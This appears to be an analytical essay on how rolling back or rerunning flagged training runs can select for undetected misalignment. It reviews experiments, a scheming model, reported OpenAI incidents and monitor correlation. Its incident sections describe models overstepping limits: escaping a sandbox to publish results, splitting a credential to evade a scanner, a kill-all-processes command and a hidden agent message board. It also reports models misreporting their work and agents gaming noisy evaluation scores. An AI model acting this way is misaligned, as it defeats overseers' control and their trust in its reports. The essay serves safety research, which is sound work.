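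Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice to produce emergent misalignment. They varied the learning schedule, which sets the size of the training updates at each point, and looked for a run that learned the advice at least as well as another but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples. The gaps they did see shrank steadily as they added test questions, so much of the apparent variation was probably measurement error. If misalignment follows from the data this reliably, a developer who changes only the random seed will keep getting the same flag until a model passes the test by chance.

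Average scores can hide differences in where models fail. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it was trained to refuse. If identically trained models have different weak points, as the title of *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) indicates, a fixed list of prompts will favour models whose weak points aren't on the list. The paper also cites evidence that prompts tend to rank similarly in jailbreak difficulty across models, which limits this effect. It also cites findings that small or fine-tuned language models can diverge even when every seed is fixed, because of tiny differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations. A developer who reruns a training stage from a checkpoint without changing anything may therefore still get a different model.

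Repeated selection can also enlarge small differences. When a judge repeatedly picks which of a small model's answers the model trains on next, the breeder's equation predicts fairly well how a trait will change. But runs that differ only in their random seed can end up moving in opposite directions, because the correlation between the judge's preferences and the trait drifts as the answers change.

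### Filtering what a model learns from

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) describes what is probably the largest experiment on selection in language models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, studied methods that train a model to agree with itself, for example across several attempts at a question. Developers like these methods because they need few human labels. The researchers applied seven of them to 108 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, each of which they had deliberately given one of four faults: reward hacking, emergent misalignment, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) or reliance on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews.

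Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 63% of runs and emergent misalignment in 72%. It reduced sycophancy in only 25% of runs and usually made it worse. For the restaurant reviews, the figure was 50%, the same as chance.

In five of the methods, the model writes answers, the method chooses, filters, scores or rewrites them, and the model then trains on the result. Africa and Mani worked out that keeping the highest-scoring of k answers should increase misalignment if higher-scoring answers are more often misaligned, and increase it more as k grows. Selection should reduce misalignment if higher-scoring answers are less often misaligned, and have no effect if the score is unrelated to misalignment.

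For most combinations of method and fault, the score was nearly unrelated to misalignment, which differed by less than 10 percentage points between low-scoring and high-scoring answers. Training still changed the models considerably. In a test on reward hacking, the researchers varied k from 1 to 16. Setting k to 1 removes selection, since there is only one answer to keep, yet it reduced reward hacking at least about as much as any larger value did. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause was a shift in the distribution of the training data, because the model was learning from its own answers to a new set of prompts. Which answers the method picked mattered much less.

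Sycophancy is the exception. As a control, the researchers trained models on a single answer to each prompt, with no scoring or selection. This reduced reward hacking by 7 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged. Sycophancy rose by 4 points with the method that selects the answer the model is most confident in, and by 8 with the one that has the model revise its own draft. The researchers single out one method as differing significantly from the control. It keeps an answer only if the model gives a matching one in another format, which makes it the most similar of the seven methods to a rollback policy.

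Africa and Mani attribute the contrast to how stable each fault is. Sycophantic answers follow a rigid template of validation and praise, so they agree with one another and pass a filter for agreement, whereas reward-hacking answers vary widely. Africa and Mani didn't test scheming, but they expect it to be a coherent fault, like sycophancy.

The weak effect of selection here is only limited evidence about rollback-and-retrain policies. Consistency scores were not designed to detect misalignment, so their r in the breeders' formula is close to zero. A monitor built for that purpose should have a higher r and select more strongly. The experiment also trained the models on the answers it selected, which a blind rerun does not do.

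The finding about data carries over better. In an informed rerun, the developer often changes the training data. That change may affect the model far more than the choice of which runs to keep, and it may have effects that nobody is testing for. Before consistency training, the models scored almost zero on StrongREJECT, a test of whether a model complies with harmful requests. Afterwards, the score had risen in 489 of 494 runs, to an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who watched only for reward hacking would have counted many of these runs as improvements.

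### A search over training methods

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) comes closest to the missing experiment. AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 searched for training methods to correct ten faults, including deception and sycophancy, in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. They tried roughly 150 methods per fault, training the model for about half an hour with each. A separate evaluator then scored the model on three to five benchmarks for that fault. The agents used the scores to decide what to try next, but the scores never entered the training objective, so the search resembles a long series of reruns informed by earlier results.

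The surviving methods did well on tests that weren't used in the search. For all ten faults, the method with the best benchmark score also beat the untrained model on a benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods chosen for further testing also beat the untrained model in almost all of the automated audits, in which another AI model tries to draw out misbehaviour over several turns. Audit results tended to improve as benchmark scores rose, which would be surprising if the search had mainly found ways to pass the benchmarks. But when the agents had only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise, which supports Bowman's emphasis on using many different monitors.

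These were small models with ordinary faults, and nobody had reason to think any of them could deliberately hide misalignment. Beating the untrained model is also an easy standard to meet, since a method could lose most of its apparent improvement on a new test and still do better than that model. Chen and colleagues point out that the best of 150 noisy scores is biased upwards.

Some of the agents exploited that noise. The researchers found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a better score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one such rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, and its method was already effective. But a developer who repeats a blind rerun until a borderline model passes is also relying on chance.

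### Repairs that only satisfy the usual test

A rerun that uses what the developer learned from the first run can fail even if the developer tries only a few alternatives. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) examined fixes that a developer might well try after finding emergent misalignment, such as diluting the bad training data with good data or training on good data afterwards.

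Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. On the usual test questions, which have nothing to do with code, the models looked well aligned even when 90% of the data was insecure code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which makes the prompt look a little like the insecure code. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22% of the time and GPT-4.1 31% of the time. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 harmless conversations also passed the usual test but failed when prompts contained cues related to code.

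In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer when asked about being bored on a road trip, but it did so 8.7% of the time when the question was about a fishing trip.

Neither the monitor's verdict nor a choice among many runs was needed to produce these models. A developer who diluted the data and repeated the usual test would have seen the flag disappear after one rerun. So for a test this narrow, undetectable misalignment can be a common result of training, and a filter can't be relied on to remove it. (The repairs did do some good, since they also reduced misbehaviour when the cues were present.)

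These experiments also suggest another reading of the early internal signal that appeared in OpenAI's persona experiment when only 5% of the examples were bad. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model trained on a mixture with only 5% insecure code still misbehaved when asked for Python strings. The signal may therefore have reflected existing misalignment that the test's prompts didn't bring out, rather than misalignment to come.

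### A simulation over generations

Developers often build a new model from the data, weights or methods of an earlier one that did well, so selection can continue over several generations. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studies this by simulating populations of models, without training any language models. Each simulated model is a collection of abstract "beliefs", and each belief has two numbers, one for how aligned it looks on a test and one for its true value to the world. A belief is deceptive if it looks good on the test but has negative value. Models that score better on the test leave more copies in the next generation.

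In the simplest version, the outcome depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the two numbers. The share of beliefs that are deceptive at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π,

which is 25% when ρ is 0 and about 10% when it is 0.8. With ρ at 0, selection raised the deceptive share from 25% to about 35%. The test can't tell good beliefs from bad ones in this case, so it removes beliefs that look bad and leaves more room for both kinds that look good, as a blind restart does with runs. With ρ at 1, no deceptive beliefs remained. The strength of selection made little difference, and the final share stayed between 19% and 21% across all the settings Eicher tried. Without new variation, stronger selection mostly just brings the population to its final state sooner.

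A second version has separate clusters of benign, neutral and deceptive beliefs. When the deceptive cluster made up 10% of the starting pool, about 32% of beliefs in the final population were deceptive. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 32% also includes beliefs from the neutral cluster that look slightly good but have slightly negative value. The neutral cluster has some of these because it is centred near zero.

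Eicher then added mutation, which randomly replaces some beliefs in each generation. Strong selection raised test scores to 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation, but true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger. This version is the most relevant to developers who modify a surviving model and test it again. Better evaluators reduced the deceptive share by about 4 percentage points, and combining them with mutation and regularly updated tests reduced it by about 9. Updating the tests alone slightly lowered true value.

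These results follow from assumptions Eicher chose, including how many beliefs start out deceptive, so the simulation can't measure how much selection real developers apply. It does show that strong selection matters more when survivors can change and be selected again.

### How hard developers' choices push

Suppose a company has a rule against training on the chain of thought, but its staff still read the chains of thought, notice a plan to cheat, and adjust the training data or the prompt. They have kept to the rule, but this fixes only the problems they can see. If it goes on long enough, the remaining problems will be those that never show up in the reasoning. The usual reply is that this process puts much less pressure on the model than a penalty in the training loss. Defenders of this reply admit that nobody knows how much less, though experiments could probably measure the difference.

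With blind reruns, the pass rate limits how much more common selection can make a trait. If a share p of all runs pass the monitor, a trait that appears in a share q of all runs can appear in at most q/p of those that pass. In MacDermott's example in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, 18% of runs pass, so selection can make any trait at most about 5.6 times as common. A kind of deception that arises in one run in a million would appear in fewer than six in a million of the runs that pass. A training penalty has no such limit, because each update can build on the last until the model regularly does something it would almost never have done at the start.

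The limit is not very reassuring when q is large, as it was for the models that Dubiński and colleagues tested with the usual questions. It also doesn't apply to a series of informed reruns, where each change to the procedure can change q.

The consistency experiments allow a rough comparison. Two of the seven methods optimise agreement directly in the loss, and they reduced reward hacking by 55 and 49 percentage points on average. The methods that choose or rewrite answers all reduced it by less than 30. The two loss-based methods also increased sycophancy more, by 19 and 10 points, compared with at most 8 for the others. This fits the reply's prediction of larger effects in both directions. But these two methods also trained on prompts built around cues known to trigger each fault, so the loss may not explain all of the difference.

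The behavioral selection model puts rewards and developers' choices into one framework. It treats an AI system's decisions as the product of many computations, called cognitive patterns. A pattern gains influence if the behaviour it causes gets it selected. Reinforcement learning selects patterns that earn reward. Developers then select again when they test the system, decide whether to release it, and change the training if they dislike what they find. A pattern's chance of ending up in the released system depends on both kinds of selection and on how readily training produces the pattern.

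The two kinds of selection can work against each other. A reward-seeker, which cares only about reward, does well in training, but developers can expose it by offering it a reward for doing something harmful. A schemer, which wants to be released, has a reason to refuse. Suppose training produces a model with the intended motives 40% of the time, a reward-seeker 50% and a schemer 10%. The developers' tests catch 80% of the reward-seekers and 10% of the schemers, and they never flag a model with the intended motives. After blind restarts, the released model has the intended motives 68% of the time, is a reward-seeker 17% and is a schemer 15%.

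These invented numbers partly support both sides of the dispute. Testing removes most of the reward-seekers and makes a good outcome much more likely. It also raises the chance of releasing a schemer by half, close to the maximum the q/p limit allows. But a schemer that mistakes a test for a real opportunity may give itself away. While models are bad at telling the two apart, developers' tests will catch more than 10% of schemers, and the chance of releasing one could fall. In this example, with everything else unchanged, it falls once the tests catch more than about 44% of schemers.

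## How AI developers have responded to flagged models

When AI developers have found misalignment in their own models, they have mostly paused, repaired something and continued. None of the best-documented cases is clearly a rollback. This matters because developers select among training runs only when they abandon one, by rolling it back or discarding the model. A pause leaves the weights unchanged. Repairing the training environment (the tasks, tools and network access a model has while it learns) affects only what the model learns next. Further training pushes the flagged weights themselves towards passing the monitor's checks.

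### Reward hacking in Claude 3.7

Bowman's essay proposing the Bumpers loop includes one example from real development work. Anthropic evaluated partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, found signs of reward hacking on coding tasks, and adjusted its usual fine-tuning methods, which partly solved the problem. Bowman calls this a limited early example. He doesn't say whether Anthropic applied the adjusted methods to an earlier checkpoint (a rollback), to the flagged model (further training) or in a fresh run (a restart). He also doesn't say how many adjustments Anthropic tried, which test it used to decide that the result was good enough, or whether it held any test back.

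A developer who retrains until every flag disappears selects as strongly as the monitor allows for models it doesn't flag. Anthropic released a model that still showed some of the flagged behaviour, so it can't have chosen that model for showing none. This weakens any selection for reward hacking that the monitor misses, but users get some of the reward hacking it catches. That seems a fair trade for cheating on code, which programmers can notice and complain about, but it would be a terrible one for scheming.

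### A model that passed the old tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a later case in more detail. It involved an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had disproved a conjecture in geometry. When staff began using the model, in a limited and monitored way, it did things that the usual evaluations had not picked up. In one test, OpenAI told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Its sandbox, the sealed-off environment it ran in, blocked this. Earlier models had given up at that point, but this one spent an hour finding a hole in the sandbox and then published the results on GitHub.

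In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential to fetch other systems' private solutions. The model split the credential into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the full credential never passed through the scanner. It wrote, both in its reasoning and in comments to the user, that it did this to get past the scanner.

OpenAI had designed its evaluations for shorter tasks, and a ten-minute test can't show what a model will do after an hour of being blocked. One set of monitors therefore detected the misalignment quite easily while another couldn't detect it, even though the model made no effort to hide it from its users. A developer who relied on the old tests alone would have accepted this model on the first run, with no rollback.

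OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It had also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, and it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that reads a whole session instead of judging each action separately, and then restored limited access. OpenAI appears to have trained the model further, and its post doesn't describe a return to earlier weights. The post mentions the ability to "roll back" as a deployment safeguard, where the phrase normally means withdrawing a release.

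Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. One of those was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill on its machine. The command timed out before it could run, so the low rating seems partly due to luck.

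OpenAI had built the safeguards in response to the same failures it replayed, so the replay was not a held-out check. It also tested the safeguards more than the model, and OpenAI notes that a replayed session may go differently by chance. Normal use after access resumed gives fresher evidence. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks and says that doing better on the new evaluations led to safer behaviour in deployment, but it gives no figures for either. It also does not say how many versions of the training it tried.

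### The pause of August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the level of hacking ability that OpenAI's safety framework calls Critical. This finding concerned Astra's abilities rather than its inclinations, so it was not a flag for misalignment.

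OpenAI explained its response in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, while researchers used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour, test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

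OpenAI "restarted" that run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It does not mention discarding any training or returning to an earlier checkpoint. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI also says that Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause covered at least one model that had not misbehaved there.

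Most of the requirements concerned the training environment. OpenAI tightened the isolation of programs written by models, cut risky workloads off from the internet and began testing the barriers continuously. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation involving tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Classifiers now read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. OpenAI estimates that all this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors.

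If OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the responsible teams, who should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI aims to send alerts within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern, so this could take about an hour, and training might reward the behaviour in that time. Pausing then prevents further damage, but someone must still decide whether to keep the updated weights, and OpenAI's post doesn't give a rule for this.

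OpenAI also now applies its core alignment methods at more stages of reinforcement learning for its most capable models, using reward models that are better at detecting and discouraging unsafe behaviour. It began aligning Astra even earlier, with interventions in pretraining. Starting early fits Hubinger's advice to steer training before a model learns to deceive. But a reward model that penalises the bad behaviour it detects carries the usual risk of teaching the model to hide that behaviour. OpenAI's repairs to the environment carry much less of this risk, because they remove opportunities for misbehaviour without revealing which signs the monitor looks for.

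They can also remove evidence. A model inclined to contact an outside server can't do so from a cluster with no connection, so its record will look clean. OpenAI's tests of Astra partly address this by restoring the opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face break-in to build "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its production safeguards, targeted them in 56% of tests. Astra never did, and it still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

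This is a large and encouraging difference, but it is hard to say how low the true rate is. OpenAI doesn't give the number of tests. At the usual 95% level, no attempts in 20 independent tests would be compatible with a true rate as high as 14%, while none in 300 would lower that limit to 1%. OpenAI says it focused especially on Astra's respect for security restrictions, which the honeypots also test, and it doesn't say whether it kept the honeypots out of the process of choosing and adjusting the model. It doesn't give the number of attempts either.

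### The model that OpenAI shelved

By the end of September, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and was preparing a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, for October, but it cancelled the release after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. She said the new model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more inclined to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that could be unsafe. OpenAI later confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

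This is the clearest case of a developer discarding a finished candidate because of a misalignment flag, and it may also become a rollback. The *Journal* reported that OpenAI hoped to produce later GPT-6 models by running more reinforcement learning on the same base model. That would be a rollback if it means going back to the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. But Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes OpenAI as continuing to refine the underlying model, which could equally mean further training. Either way, OpenAI was looking for the cause of the regression, so its next attempt should be better informed.

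The cause of the overreach may be difficult to separate from the improvements OpenAI wanted. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* lists the new model's improvements, which included better writing and less "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its bounds and getting it to persist when a task is hard. If the same training produces both persistence and overreach, a developer will be tempted to look for a version that persists but passes the tests for overreach. Such a version might have learned when to stop and ask, or it might overreach only where nobody tests. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a similar conflict, between reward terms, harmed monitorability. Here the conflict would act through the choice of the next training recipe as well as through training itself.

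The reports identify the kinds of test that GPT-6.1 Astra failed, but not how many earlier candidates had failed them or what its replacement will have to pass. The replacement will probably face the same tests. If OpenAI also used them to diagnose the fault, passing them will be weaker evidence that the repair worked than passing tests not used in the repair.

### Since October 2026

OpenAI's second pause of the year came after an agent in a training run got through a gap in the network restrictions in September and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and paused all other training, evaluation and inference with tools for its most capable models, which did not include GPT-6.1 Astra.

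OpenAI resumed training on 1 October without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It had first set teams of its own agents to break out of their restricted environments and repaired the previously unknown flaws they found. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents these changes as stronger containment for training and evaluation. OpenAI therefore paused training and made repairs, but the newspaper did not report whether the run stopped in September continued, went back to a checkpoint or ended.

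The same newspaper reported that Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. A monitoring gap like this would matter a great deal to a developer who chooses among training runs, because even an excellent classifier would not flag a run that exploited it.

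OpenAI has also published guidelines relevant to reruns. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. The guidelines include an analysis of previous runs and the ability to roll back. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they also recommend penalising models during grading for exploiting their training environments, while hiding the chain of thought from the graders, which OpenAI had failed to do in the accidental exposure it disclosed in May. The guidelines further recommend limiting how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before training has to stop.

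*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes OpenAI's recommendation that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, so that they can remove its effects. Restoring a flagged model's old weights doesn't remove its influence on other models it has already helped train. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, so the guidelines are better evidence of what it thinks a careful developer should do than of what happened in any particular run.

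By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. It was also measuring monitorability during training and before deployment. Holding back models with unreadable reasoning selects against one kind of undetectable misalignment, provided the measurement stays reliable. OpenAI has since proposed similar measures for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes the proposed shared capability thresholds, the first of which would depend mainly on whether developers can still monitor their models.

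InfoCom also relays Anthropic's statement that it had delayed pretraining new advanced models by six weeks. Anthropic said it made that decision independently of any security incidents, so by its account the delay was not a response to a flagged model.

### Finding the last sound checkpoint

None of these responses follows an explicit procedure for returning to an earlier point in training. A proposal from August 2026, written in response to the summer's incidents, sets one out. Its "rewind-fix-check loop" comes from verification, the branch of engineering that looks for faults in chips and self-driving cars before they reach customers. In this loop, developers rewind to the point where training went wrong, try an improved method, and check how well it holds up under severe pressure from reinforcement learning and testing. They repeat this until the result is good enough, then proceed carefully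 and keep checking that their assumptions still hold.

According to the proposal, AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. It would add a coverage map, a list of the combinations of conditions that tests ought to cover. These might combine manoeuvres, traffic and weather for a self-driving car, or the kind of request, who made it and how the model should react for a language model. Suppose a map has five kinds of request, four kinds of requester and three proper reactions, which makes 60 combinations. Covering OpenAI's long-horizon failures would add a fourth dimension, session length. With three lengths there are 180 combinations, and a developer who had tested only short sessions would see that 120 were untested. Developers who turn each failure into new tests of this kind are less likely to repair only one symptom.

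The map helps only if developers can find a checkpoint without the fault to return to, and this is the main difficulty. A checkpoint that passed every test may already contain the fault. Suppose the fault was equally likely to arise at any stage, and each inspection has an independent 70% chance of catching it. When the first flag appears, there is a 30% chance that the previous checkpoint already had the fault and a 9% chance that the one before it did. Going back three checkpoints would leave a risk of less than 3%. But misses are often not independent. If a fault appears only in long sessions and no test covers them, the developer can go back through any number of passing checkpoints without reaching a sound one.

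To diagnose a fault, Bowman recommends, among other steps, writing a new test for it and running that test on the old checkpoints. This finds where the fault began, unless the model was already hiding it by then. Bowman also recommends keeping good records of which checkpoints were trained while a faulty environment was in use. These records don't depend on the monitor, so they can rule out a checkpoint even when it passes every test. Above all, Bowman recommends thorough testing as training proceeds, which makes it more likely that a checkpoint marked as good is good.

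The incidents of that summer show that a problem can begin well before a developer discovers it. According to the proposal, OpenAI's agents had been running a hidden message board inside an internal software repository since early May. OpenAI wiped it in July without knowing it was there, and the agents rebuilt it within days by another route. Rolling back to a June checkpoint could therefore have restored a model from a period when the board was already running. Restoring an earlier checkpoint would not have helped much if the next model could still find the messages, so the developer would also have had to clean the environment.

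Rewinding is also slow and expensive. The proposal suggests dividing training into shorter phases, so that developers find problems sooner, and testing fixes with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights that developers can easily remove. These shortcuts have problems of their own, according to the proposal. It is also meant for models that are already mostly aligned, and describes an advanced model that is actively working against its testers as a much harder problem, closer to computer security than to ordinary safety testing.

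### The missing counts

For someone trying to estimate selection, the published accounts leave out most of what matters.

| Case | What the developer did | Number of attempts | Test used to accept the result | Held-out check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | Changed fine-tuning; a rollback is possible but not stated | Not given | Not given | None described |
| OpenAI's long-horizon model | Paused access, apparently trained further, added monitoring | Not given | Replays of earlier failures, with the new safeguards | None described; later use reported without figures |
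| OpenAI's August pause | Paused, repaired the environment, changed alignment training | Not given | New requirements for the largest run; for Astra, tests that included honeypots | None described in the announcements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Discarded the candidate; hoped to reuse the base model | Not given | Failed tests of honesty and scope; none given for a successor | None described |
| OpenAI's September pause | Stopped one run, paused others, repaired the environment | Not given | Attempts by OpenAI's agents to break out | None described |

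The number of attempts is the most serious omission. When runs share a recipe of unknown quality, a pass after several flags can be much weaker evidence than a pass on the first run, yet a developer could announce both in the same words. The number is also hard to define. If a team tries six changes on small models and then uses the best one in a large run, it has done only one large run, but the monitor has already influenced the choice six times.

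Outsiders also see an unrepresentative sample of cases. They hear about a flagged model when its failure reaches the public, delays a product or makes a useful example, but they are much less likely to hear about a rerun that fixed the problem in a week. The public record therefore can't supply the pass rate needed to calculate how much more common selection could have made a hidden fault. It would also omit the models that matter most for this question, since a model whose misalignment escaped every monitor would be recorded as a success.

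The record can still show that monitors miss problems, as OpenAI's old evaluations did, and that developers sometimes give up a release when a test goes badly. It could show that selection had occurred if a developer published the results of every run, including the failures, and later found a hidden fault in one that had passed. OpenAI's guidelines call for an analysis of previous runs, so the company may already have some of the necessary figures. Publishing the number of flagged candidates would reveal little about how OpenAI trains its models, though a company might reasonably fear bad publicity.

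## Ways to keep a monitor informative through repeated rollbacks

Even a developer who counted and published every training attempt would need monitors that were still informative on the tenth. Some proposals protect the monitors by keeping one in reserve or combining several. Others restrict what developers may do after a monitor flags a problem, or how often they may do it.

### A monitor that has not influenced anything

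Developers can diagnose, retrain and test with most of their monitors but hold one out, running it only on the model they intend to release. By then they have changed the training procedure until the other monitors stopped flagging the model, so a pass from those monitors may be weak evidence that it is aligned. None of these changes responded to the held-out monitor. If it catches 90% of misaligned models in general, it should also catch about 90% of those that pass the other monitors, provided its misses are unrelated to theirs. A developer who thinks the final model is 50% likely to be misaligned can then be 91% confident that it is aligned after a clean result, if the held-out monitor never flags an aligned model.

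This benefit depends on informed reruns, where developers learn from the monitors' results before training again. They can't steer towards passing a test whose results they have never seen. Under blind reruns, the order of the tests doesn't affect which runs survive, because a run has to pass every monitor anyway.

In his essay for Anthropic, Bowman advises introducing new monitors late. This makes sense because a monitor that didn't exist during the first twenty rounds can't have influenced them, and it is easier to show that a monitor didn't exist than that nobody looked at its results. A late monitor may still be closely related to earlier failures. For example, OpenAI added new evaluations after its long-horizon model got past the old ones, but it built them from the failures they then had to catch.

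If developers hold a monitor back until the end of training, a fault that it would have caught early goes unnoticed until then, when rolling back discards the most work. The monitor also keeps its full value only until it flags something. If developers then retrain until the flag disappears, it has become one of the working monitors, and they need another to hold back. Bowman hopes for half a dozen good methods in all, so a developer can lose only a few monitors this way.

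A monitor can also go out of date without anyone using it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes meant to detect deception, scored on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. It cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes averaged 0.376 on unfamiliar material after reinforcement learning that had never optimised against them. The paper also compares a frozen probe with one refitted for each condition. Both were perfect on fresh examples like those used for fitting, but on one set of other trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted one scored 0.080, meaning it had the answers almost exactly backwards. Developers should therefore test a held-out probe on known lies and known truths from the current model before relying on it for the final decision.

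### Nanda and Schoen on internal signals

Neel Nanda and Bronson Schoen, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about how carefully developers need to protect such checks in an exchange under Nanda's post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. They were discussing training on a model's internals, for instance by adding a probe's score to the reward, rather than rollback.

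Nanda worries most about methods that keep retraining the probe, say every hundred steps. A model may learn to evade a frozen probe, but developers can probably fit a new one to the finished model and use that as a check. Repeated retraining blocks each new way of evading the probe, which would tend to produce a model that no probe can read easily. He admits that retraining would probably also make the technique more effective, and that whether a new probe will still work after training against a frozen one is an open empirical question. A commenter objected that if a model's representations shift once in a way that a new probe can still read, later shifts will probably be readable too. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on the model to become unreadable to probes in general, and that eventually it will.

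Schoen argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought for earlier evidence, and the internals for evidence earlier still, but one who trains on the internals has no earlier evidence to check. If the bad signs then vanish, the obvious possibility is that the internals have become obfuscated. Schoen therefore wants a held-out detector that developers are confident the training has not compromised. He doubts that companies would wait for one, because he thinks they apply an "inverted burden of proof", assuming that a useful method causes no obfuscation until somebody proves that it does.

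Nanda answered that interpretability includes many techniques, so if linear probes fail, nonlinear probes or probes for other concepts may still work. He also thinks it is an open question whether interpretability is useful as a final test yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector.

Both arguments apply to rollback with less force, because selection among runs is much weaker than training. If a developer uses a frozen probe to decide which runs to discard, the selection favours runs that this probe can't read. If the developer refits the probe to every new run, the selection favours runs that no such probe can read, though more slowly than training would, and the developer should hold out a different kind of tool for the final check. Schoen's standard is better for a release decision. Nanda is defending research, and the possibility that some other probe may still work is a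 good reason to do research, but it isn't enough for the last check before release.

### Three monitors with one blind spot

Developers can also require a model to pass several monitors. In an example with invented numbers, 30% of runs are aligned and always pass, and each monitor misses 10% of misaligned runs. In the last two rows of the table, all the monitors share a blind spot that covers 5% of misaligned runs, and their other misses are unrelated.

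| Monitors | Misaligned runs that pass them all | Misaligned share of passing runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 19% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 2.3% |
| Three, independent | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Three, with a shared blind spot | 5% | 10% |
| Any larger number, with the same blind spot | 5% | 10% |

Aligned runs make up 30% of all runs, and misaligned runs that pass a single monitor make up another 7%, so 19% of the runs that pass (7 out of 37) are misaligned. Three independent monitors reduce that share to almost zero. Three monitors that are individually just as good, but all miss the same 5% of misaligned runs, only halve it. Two independent monitors do better than any number that share this gap, so the correlation between misses matters more than the number of monitors.

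The nearest measurements come from language models that judge text. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Each model was wrong about a third of the time. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the questions, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such question in the thousand. Kohli converts the average correlation φ between two judges' errors into an effective number of independent votes:

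k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges. With φ at 0.39, nine judges are worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of further judges with the same correlation could raise this above 2.6. In the blind-spot illustration, φ is 0.47 among misaligned runs, well within the range of 0.16 to 0.60 that Kohli found between pairs of judges.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported higher correlations between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using a different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models' errors were correlated with those of another kind of judge. The problem may also grow, since *Great Models Think Alike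 and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as models become more capable.

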